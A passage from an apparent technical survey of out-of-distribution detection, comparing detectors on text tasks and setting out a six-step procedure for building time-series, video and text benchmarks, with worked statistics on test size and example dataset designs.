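The full detector learns many queries. For each one, it pools the tokens of the new text, pools all the training tokens in the same way, and measures the difference along $w$. The OOD score is the sum of the squared differences. Training makes these differences small on ID texts, and an extra term keeps the queries from shrinking to zero, which would make every difference vanish.

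The paper tests this on the BBC-trained summariser described earlier and on English–French translation. The table gives mean FPR95 under the ID-side convention.

| Detector | Summarisation, input features | Translation, output |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, averaged features | 39.69% | 84.28% |
| Nearest neighbour, averaged features | 60.56% | 81.10% |
| Deep SVDD, averaged features | 27.84% | 85.74% |
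| Perplexity | Not applicable | 77.08% |
| AP-OOD | 4.67% | 70.37% |

On summarisation, AP-OOD reduces mean FPR95 to 4.67%, from 27.84% with the best earlier method. Most of the gain comes from CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, where FPR95 drops from 74.20% to 12.88%. On translation, the mean falls only from 77.08% to 70.37%, so the detector still accepts most OOD texts. Three of the eight OOD sets come from the same translation competition as the training data, which may make them unreasonably hard. Leaving them out lowers AP-OOD's average to about 61%, which is still poor, so averaging is evidently not the main obstacle in translation.

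On summarisation inputs, attention pooling with $\beta = 0.25$ had an FPR95 of 3.96%, compared with 39.69% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which uses averages. An ablation with $\beta = 0$ also uses averages and had 58.64%, but it is a less fair baseline and makes the benefit of attention pooling look larger. It probably did worse than the Mahalanobis distance because it groups its queries in fours, and with equal weights each group collapses into a single direction. It then compares texts along 256 directions instead of 1,024.

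Real OOD texts may not resemble the toy example, in which averaging hides a few revealing tokens. The researchers looked at which tokens received the most weight and found it hard to trace a text's unfamiliarity to any small group of them.

A direct test would insert one OOD paragraph into ID documents of increasing length. Under plain averaging, the paragraph's influence is inversely proportional to the document's length, so detection should get steadily worse as documents get longer. The test also needs documents with an ID paragraph inserted in the same way, because a detector might respond to the abrupt change of subject.

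### Why nudging pixels doesn't work on tokens

ODIN, the image method from Liang and colleagues, changes an input slightly before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log p(\hat y \mid x)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the direction to change each pixel to make the classifier more confident in its chosen class $\hat y$. The method moves every pixel a tiny step $\varepsilon$ in that direction, which tends to raise confidence more for ID images than for OOD ones. The full method also uses a temperature setting to flatten the classifier's probabilities. With both steps, the share of OOD images missed in one test fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

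Small perturbations work on images because a pixel can change from 0.500 to 0.501 and still be valid, but no word is 0.1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". A program can slightly change the vector that represents a token, but the result usually isn't the vector of any real token. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) describes methods that then search for the nearest real token. After a small step, that is normally the original token, so the text stays the same. A step large enough to reach another token may replace "good" with "bad".

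Papers disagree about whether ODIN applies to text. *NoiER* (2021) calls it applicable to any classification model, while Ren and colleagues write that it can't be applied directly to discrete sequences. They instead perturbed the features entering the network's last layer, which gave an AUROC of 0.697 on the bacterial DNA, compared with 0.634 for MSP. This variant of ODIN can therefore help with discrete data, but it doesn't measure how the classifier responds to a small change in the input. GradNorm, the method in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), avoids the problem by computing its score from gradients without changing the input.

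### Paraphrase, negation and word order

People can't change text by tiny amounts, but they can edit it to change one property and keep others. For example, they could edit the sentence "The plot is clever and moves quickly" to test a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

| Edit | Edited sentence | What stays the same | What the OOD score should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "A smart story with a brisk pace" | Meaning | Hardly change |
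| Negation | "The plot isn't clever and doesn't move quickly" | Subject and most words | Hardly change, though the predicted label should flip |
| Word order | "Quickly plot and the moves clever is" | Words and length | Rise |

Whether a detector should flag negated text depends on the application. A negative review is as normal as a positive one, but "don't book me a flight" may be outside what a booking assistant can handle. Benchmark authors have to decide this before they run any detectors, and their edits must have the intended effect. The "negation" test in Arora and colleagues' challenge data, for example, adds "and false is not true" to a sentence. The added phrase contains a negative word but doesn't negate anything in the original.

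Scrambling the words in a sentence is an especially useful test because it changes only their order, just as shuffling does with sensor readings. A detector that averages fixed word vectors gives the original and scrambled sentences the same score. Attention pooling has the same limitation because a weighted sum also ignores the order of its terms. Either pooling method can distinguish the two sentences only if the network that computes the token features takes order into account, as transformers normally do.

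The best measure for such tests is the share of pairs in which the edited text scores higher than its original, with ties counted as half. This share should be close to 1 for scrambled sentences and near 0.5 for paraphrases. The paraphrases' scores should also barely differ from the originals' scores. Each text serves as its own control, so differences in subject between texts can't influence the result.

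Paraphrases are the hardest edits to produce without introducing other differences. A program can swap or shuffle words by rule, but a person or a language model has to write a paraphrase, and if a model writes it, a detector may respond to the model's style. Paraphrasing both the ID and the OOD texts with the same model reduces this risk. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) uses a similar design to test detectors of machine-written text. It applies character and word changes to both human and machine texts but not to the reference texts, so an edit doesn't indicate which group a text belongs to. Under the character changes, AUROC ranged from 0.839 to 0.998 across three detectors.

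## How to build the missing benchmarks

The faults in existing tests suggest a six-step procedure for building time series, video and text benchmarks. Researchers have recommended or tried parts of it, mostly on images. Advice without a named source is an inference from those faults.

### 1. Decide whether to look for novelty or errors

A detector can look for unfamiliar inputs or for inputs that the model gets wrong, and the two groups overlap only partly. A fitness watch may mistake slow running for walking, although its developers trained it on both. It may also recognise running correctly when the data comes from a new brand of sensor.

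In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge safety monitors by the errors they catch. They simulated a perfect OOD detector for several image classifiers. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. When the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector also rejected many correct answers. One classifier was 93.7% accurate on ordinary images and 80.4% accurate on moderately brightened ones, so flagging every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

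The 7% figure would be much higher if OOD inputs were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes. The classifier gets all 100 wrong and, at 93.7% accuracy, about 624 of the other 9,900. A perfect OOD detector would catch 100 of the 724 errors, or 14%.

The best score can also depend on the target. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) trained ten models to predict the type of precipitation, then tested them on a mix of familiar data and data from other months and colder climates. F1-AUC measures how well a score separates good predictions from bad ones as the share of accepted predictions varies.

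| Score | AUROC for OOD inputs | F1-AUC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the ten models' combined prediction | 0.662 | 58.2% |
| Disagreement among the ten models | 0.837 | 56.9% |

Confidence was the best of five scores at finding errors, and a measure of disagreement was the best at finding OOD inputs. Using disagreement to find errors hurt performance less than using confidence to find OOD inputs, so someone who needed both would probably choose disagreement.

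Errors can become common even when no single input is new. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) includes artificial signals that each combine one of two slow oscillations with one of two fast ones. The slow part matches the label in 80% or 90% of training signals but in only 10% of test signals. The fast part matches it in 75% of both. An ordinary network learns to rely on the slow part, and its accuracy falls from 74.5% to 9.8%. Yet all four combinations occur in training. If the two parts are independent given the label, they point to different labels in about 33% of training signals and 70% of test signals. A detector that flagged exactly these conflicting signals would have an AUROC of only 0.69.

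*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the detectors rather than the target. A classifier can separate cats from trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs. For a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Confidence measures uncertainty about the label, so photographs that show several known objects get low confidence. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from those of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

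The text example is less convincing. With a classifier trained on MNLI sentence pairs, confidence-based scores accepted more than 95% of SNLI pairs and more than 92% of QNLI pairs as in-distribution. But SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, so the classifier's high confidence may have been justified. QNLI is better evidence because its labels instead record whether a sentence answers a question.

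Estimating the density of the ID data doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A bad model that places the ID data far below 0 ranks larger values as more unusual and reaches 0.921. The ideal score is the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, which depends on the OOD data as well as the ID data. Benchmark designers therefore have to state which kinds of unfamiliar input their benchmark represents.

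Li and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether a model should handle a change or flag it. The right response can also differ between shifts. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that corrupted data may be best discarded, while other unfamiliar data could help a model adapt.

Errors are the better target when wrong answers cause the harm and people can establish the right ones, while novelty is better when the new thing matters in itself, such as an unknown disease. Lin and colleagues describe a move from detecting new classes towards detecting failures. A benchmark can serve both purposes if it records whether each item's class is new, whether its source is new, and whether a given model got it wrong. The third label is easy to get for a classifier but takes more work for generated text, which people have to rate. This label also applies to only one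 model, so researchers should publish the model's answers along with the scores.

### 2. Cross classes with sources

To separate novelty from source artifacts, a benchmark needs known and new classes from both known and new sources. A source can be a device, a site, a website or anything else that leaves traces in the data. The table shows the AUROC of two imaginary detectors when the ID data have known classes and known sources. One perfectly detects new classes and ignores sources, and the other perfectly detects new sources and ignores classes.

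| OOD data | Detector of new classes | Detector of new sources |
|---|---|---|
| New class, known source | 1 | 0.5 |
| Known class, new source | 0.5 | 1 |
| New class, new source | 1 | 1 |

Tests that borrow their OOD data from another dataset usually include only the last row, where both detectors look perfect.

*OpenMIBOOD* nearly covers the full grid, using microscope images of tumour cells. The ID images show one type of tumour, recorded with one scanner. The table gives the AUROC of its top-ranked detector, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network.

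| | Known tumour type | New tumour type |
|---|---|---|
| Known scanner and staining | ID data | 0.715 and 0.738 |
| New scanner or staining | 0.986 and 0.998 | 0.990 to 0.997 |

The detector is excellent at detecting a change of equipment but mediocre at detecting a new tumour. This difference doesn't show in its average of 0.918 on the near-OOD sets, because five of the seven sets change both the equipment and the tumour. The paper attributes the difference to the detector's use of early layers, which respond to colours and edges.

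The FPR95 results are worse, at 84% and 87% on the two sets that change only the tumour. These figures are probably the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. The paper defines the measure with ID and OOD reversed, but its values are all multiples of 1/251, which matches the 251 images in the ID test set.

The grid doesn't quite test new classes, because the classifier separates dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue, and those labels still apply to a new tumour. A benchmark of activities or user requests could instead hold out whole classes. It should repeat the test with different classes held out, because one choice may happen to be easy.

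The benchmark's developers should remove differences in format before comparing sources. For example, *OpenMIBOOD* crops black borders from surgical videos and rotates brain scans from one machine that stored them in a different orientation. The developers should also record how any two sets differ. Liang and Zou (2022) found that existing benchmarks of distribution shift lacked such records, and their *MetaShift* provides them for 12,868 sets of photographs.

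A benchmark should report a separate result for each cell of the grid. OpenOOD's full-spectrum rankings count familiar classes from new sources as in-distribution, whereas *OpenMIBOOD* treats detecting them as a goal. Its reason is that a medical classifier with little training data may fail on images from a new scanner. With separate results, a hospital can decide whether its detector should flag such images.

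A benchmark should report the classifier's accuracy on known classes beside each detection result. Some methods train the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers. When Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, detection of most new classes improved, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on images with covariate shifts, which change the input but not its class. Reporting only AUROC would show the improved detection and leave out the drop in accuracy.

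### 3. Split by source and check the labels

Time-series windows from the same person resemble one another, and so do frames from the same video. If researchers split them at random, near-copies of the training data end up in the test set. Researchers should keep all the data from each person, device and site on one side of the split, and test on later dates than they train on. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when the test data come from a new source.

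| Dataset | Task | What is new | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Sleep stages from brain recordings | Recording machine | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| SEDFx | Sleep stages from brain recordings | Age group | 72.5% | 67.3% |
| PCL | Imagined movements from brain recordings | Research group | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| HHAR | Activities from phones and watches | Device | 93.4% | 84.4% |
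| LSA64 | Signs in Argentinian Sign Language, on video | Signers | 86.6% | 53.4% |

The classifier mislabels nearly half of the signs from new signers. A detector that flags clips of these signers raises false alarms if it is meant to find new signs, but many of its alarms are useful if it is meant to find the classifier's errors.

Real sources are better than simulated ones for the main results. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that predict a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. Most did well on artificial corruptions, such as added noise, but generally failed on natural changes of style, place or time. This task concerns whole datasets rather than single inputs, so the evidence is indirect. Artificial edits still help explain why a detector fails, because they change one thing at a time.

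Developers then need to check that the OOD items really are OOD. Guérin and colleagues describe OpenImage-O, an image set for ImageNet that keeps only pictures that two annotators independently labelled as OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in 4.9% of a sample from this set, so a second annotator helps but isn't enough. Guérin and colleagues add that images people find clear may be too easy for a detector. Developers could therefore keep the items on which annotators disagree as a separate group, and report results with and without it.

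For sensors, labelling has to happen during recording, for instance with the help of a video filmed at the same time.

### 4. Run trivial baselines

A trivial baseline uses only information that shouldn't settle the question.

| Data | Baselines |
|---|---|
| Time series | Original length, mean and spread of each channel, share of zeros or repeated values, time index |
| Video | One frame, average brightness, frame rate, clip length |
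| Text | Token count, word counts without order, dates mentioned |

Researchers can run each baseline without OOD data by scoring an input by how far its value lies from the ID average. They can also train a small classifier on labelled ID and OOD examples, as Arora and colleagues did with word counts. The classifier is a stricter check for artifacts, but its inputs must be limited to the trivial features. A large network trained on the whole input can separate almost any two datasets, so its success would be weak evidence of artifacts.

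If a baseline does about as well as the best detector on a pair, or has an AUROC near 0, developers can sometimes fix the pair by comparing only similar items, such as texts of about the same length. If that doesn't work, they should mark the pair as easy and leave it out of the ranking. They should still keep it in the benchmark as a check, because a detector that fails on an easy pair is not ready for use.

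Word counts need more care than length, because new topics bring new words. The grid helps because, if the aim is to test for new intents, word counts should not predict which of two sources a known request came from.

An estimate of the best achievable result is useful too. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. If even this classifier can't separate them, the network's features are probably the problem, and a new score computed from those features is unlikely to help. With features from their largest network, which was trained on internet images, the classifier still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. This shortfall is only an estimate of the limit for scores based on the same features, because a non-linear score could do better, although Li and colleagues treat it as a hard limit.

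### 5. Make the test large enough

A measured AUROC varies with the choice of test items. Hanley and McNeil published the usual approximation for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$ with $n_O$ OOD and $n_I$ ID items,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_O-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_I-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_O\, n_I},$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

One of the datasets in Gungor and colleagues' benchmark has 74 test series, or about 37 ID and 37 OOD. If the AUROC is 0.7, then $Q_1 = 0.538$, $Q_2 = 0.576$ and

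$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 36 \times 0.048 + 36 \times 0.086}{37 \times 37}} \approx 0.06.$$

The 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.82, which is too wide to rank most detectors. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 340 items of each kind. The scores of two detectors tested on the same items share much of their random variation, so researchers should calculate the uncertainty of the difference between the scores directly.

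The formula assumes independent items. Suppose a benchmark has $n$ windows, with $m$ from each recording, and the correlation between windows from the same recording is $\rho$. For estimating an average, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent windows. With 1,000 windows from 20 recordings, $m$ is 50. If $\rho = 0.5$, the result is 1,000/25.5, or about 39. A benchmark with 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD windows of this kind would measure AUROC about as imprecisely as the one with 74 series.

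Cutting more windows from the same recordings barely helps. With 20 recordings and $\rho = 0.5$, the effective number of independent windows can never exceed 20/0.5 = 40, however many windows are cut. Taking ten windows from each of 100 recordings, 1,000 in total, gives an effective number of 182. To reach about 340 with 50 windows per person, a benchmark needs about 175 people.

In *OpenMIBOOD*, for example, the 251 ID test images of cells come from five slides. If the within-slide correlation were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about ten independent images. In the surgical benchmark, all 427 ID test frames come from one operation. The OOD sets are on average 24 and 59 times as large as these ID sets, respectively, but extra OOD images can't make up for having so few ID slides and operations.

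The correlation is rarely known in advance, and the formula is only a rough guide for AUROC. A practical alternative is to resample whole recordings or people many times, with replacement, and recalculate the AUROC each time. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. This can't work with a single operation.

Estimating false-alarm rates requires long recordings. If false alarms occur independently and a monitor raises none in $T$ hours, the 95% upper limit on its true false-alarm rate is about $3/T$ per hour, so after three days without a false alarm, the true rate could still be one a day.

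### 6. Tune on different data and keep some hidden

Tuning a detector on the OOD test data inflates its results, and so can tuning it on other data of the same kind. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, recommend using three datasets:

1. Fit the detector to ID data.
2. Choose its settings with a second dataset as OOD.
3. Test it with a third dataset as OOD.
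4. Repeat this for every suitable combination and average the results.

The comparison included an ordinary image classifier trained to separate the first two datasets. It was almost perfect on new images from those two, but its average accuracy fell to 68% (guessing would give 50%) when the OOD images came from the third. The best real detector, ODIN, stayed below 80%. Methods with more adjustable parts tended to lose the most accuracy.

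An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unknown" class made from cups and skyscrapers. It classified bottles and cans as unknown because they resemble cups, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

*OpenMIBOOD* breaks this rule by tuning on separate samples of the same near-OOD sets that it uses for testing. Its top-ranked detector uses those samples to set each layer's weight. Most of these samples involve a new scanner or staining procedure, so tuning may have made the detector more sensitive to equipment.

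Malinin and colleagues do better with their driving data, where the OOD scenes for development come from different cities (Skolkovo, Modiin and Innopolis) than those for the final test (Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor). In their translation data, however, the unusual sentences for both development and the final test come from Reddit.

A hidden test set prevents developers from tuning on the answers, provided the organisers limit the number of submissions. It also reduces contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. In an OOD test, a pretrained model's training data may include the supposedly new classes as well as the old ones. The video networks in *MultiOOD*, for example, had probably been trained on many of the "unknown" actions.

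Public text such as CLINC150 is the most likely to end up in models' training data, so a text benchmark needs new items regularly, perhaps every year. Developers should replace the ID and OOD texts together, because if only the OOD texts were new, a detector could tell them apart by date. Even hidden texts become less secure once researchers send them to a company's model.

A model may score lower on new items than on old ones because its training data included the old ones (contamination) or because the new ones are harder. A control model whose training data predate both sets helps to separate these explanations. If the newer model's score falls much more than the control's, contamination is the more likely cause.

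### Datasets to start from

*WOODS* has the same classes from several sources, which most OOD tests lack. It tests whether classifiers cope with new sources, so it has no OOD classes. Researchers could create them by leaving some HHAR activities or LSA64 signs out of the training data and retraining the classifier. The sleep datasets suit this less well because they have only a few sleep stages to split into known and OOD classes. *WOODS* also includes datasets on electricity demand and emotions in conversation, but these vary by time or situation rather than by source.

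*Shifts* is much larger, with ten million entries in its weather data, though readings from neighbouring places and hours are far from independent. Its standard OOD sets differ from the training data in both season and climate. The full data cover a year and every climate type, so researchers could rearrange them to change only one of these at a time.

The 600,000 driving scenes are labeled by location, season, time of day and weather, which would allow a similar grid of places and conditions. The task is to predict where vehicles will go, so there are no classes to hold out. The published scores detected OOD scenes with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so this test is not too easy. The model's uncertainty may mostly reflect how unpredictable other drivers are.

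The translation part compares news with Reddit posts, and word counts would probably separate the two. But its OOD sentences, which come from Reddit, are also labeled for seven kinds of unusual language. Comparing labeled Reddit sentences with unlabeled ones would keep the source the same.

Wild-Time, a 2022 collection, tests classifiers on data from after their training period. It includes dated news headlines and research paper titles, which could supply known topics from new periods. Leaving some topics out of training would add new classes. But these texts are old and public, so they suit small models with known training data better than general language models.

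None of these collections is ready to use as an OOD benchmark. The table sketches a benchmark for each data type. In the time-series design, each person wears two brands of watch at once, so the device changes while the movement stays the same. The video design uses opposite actions because a clip of a drawer opening and one of it closing can contain nearly the same frames. The text design compares two channels through which customers contact the same company.

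| | Time series | Video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognise ten activities | Recognise 20 household actions | Sort requests to a travel company into 50 intents |
| New classes | Three hidden activities, changed in each round | One action from each opposite pair | Intents that resemble the remaining ones |
| New sources | Second brand of watch | Unfamiliar rooms | Transcribed calls instead of typed messages |
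| Split | By person, with about 175 people in the test | By person and room | By customer and date |
| Possible starting data | HHAR | LSA64, with signs in place of household actions | CLINC150, for tuning only |
| Controls | Channel means, time index, delayed and reordered readings | One frame, reversed clips | Token count, word counts, scrambled and repeated text |
| Metrics | AUROC for each cell of the grid, errors caught, detection delay, false alarms per hour | AUROC for each cell, errors caught, change in AUROC under each control | AUROC for each cell, errors caught, valid requests rejected at a fixed catch rate |
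| Main cost | Recruiting people and labelling activities from video | Filming every action in every room | Yearly collection, checked by people who know all 50 intents |
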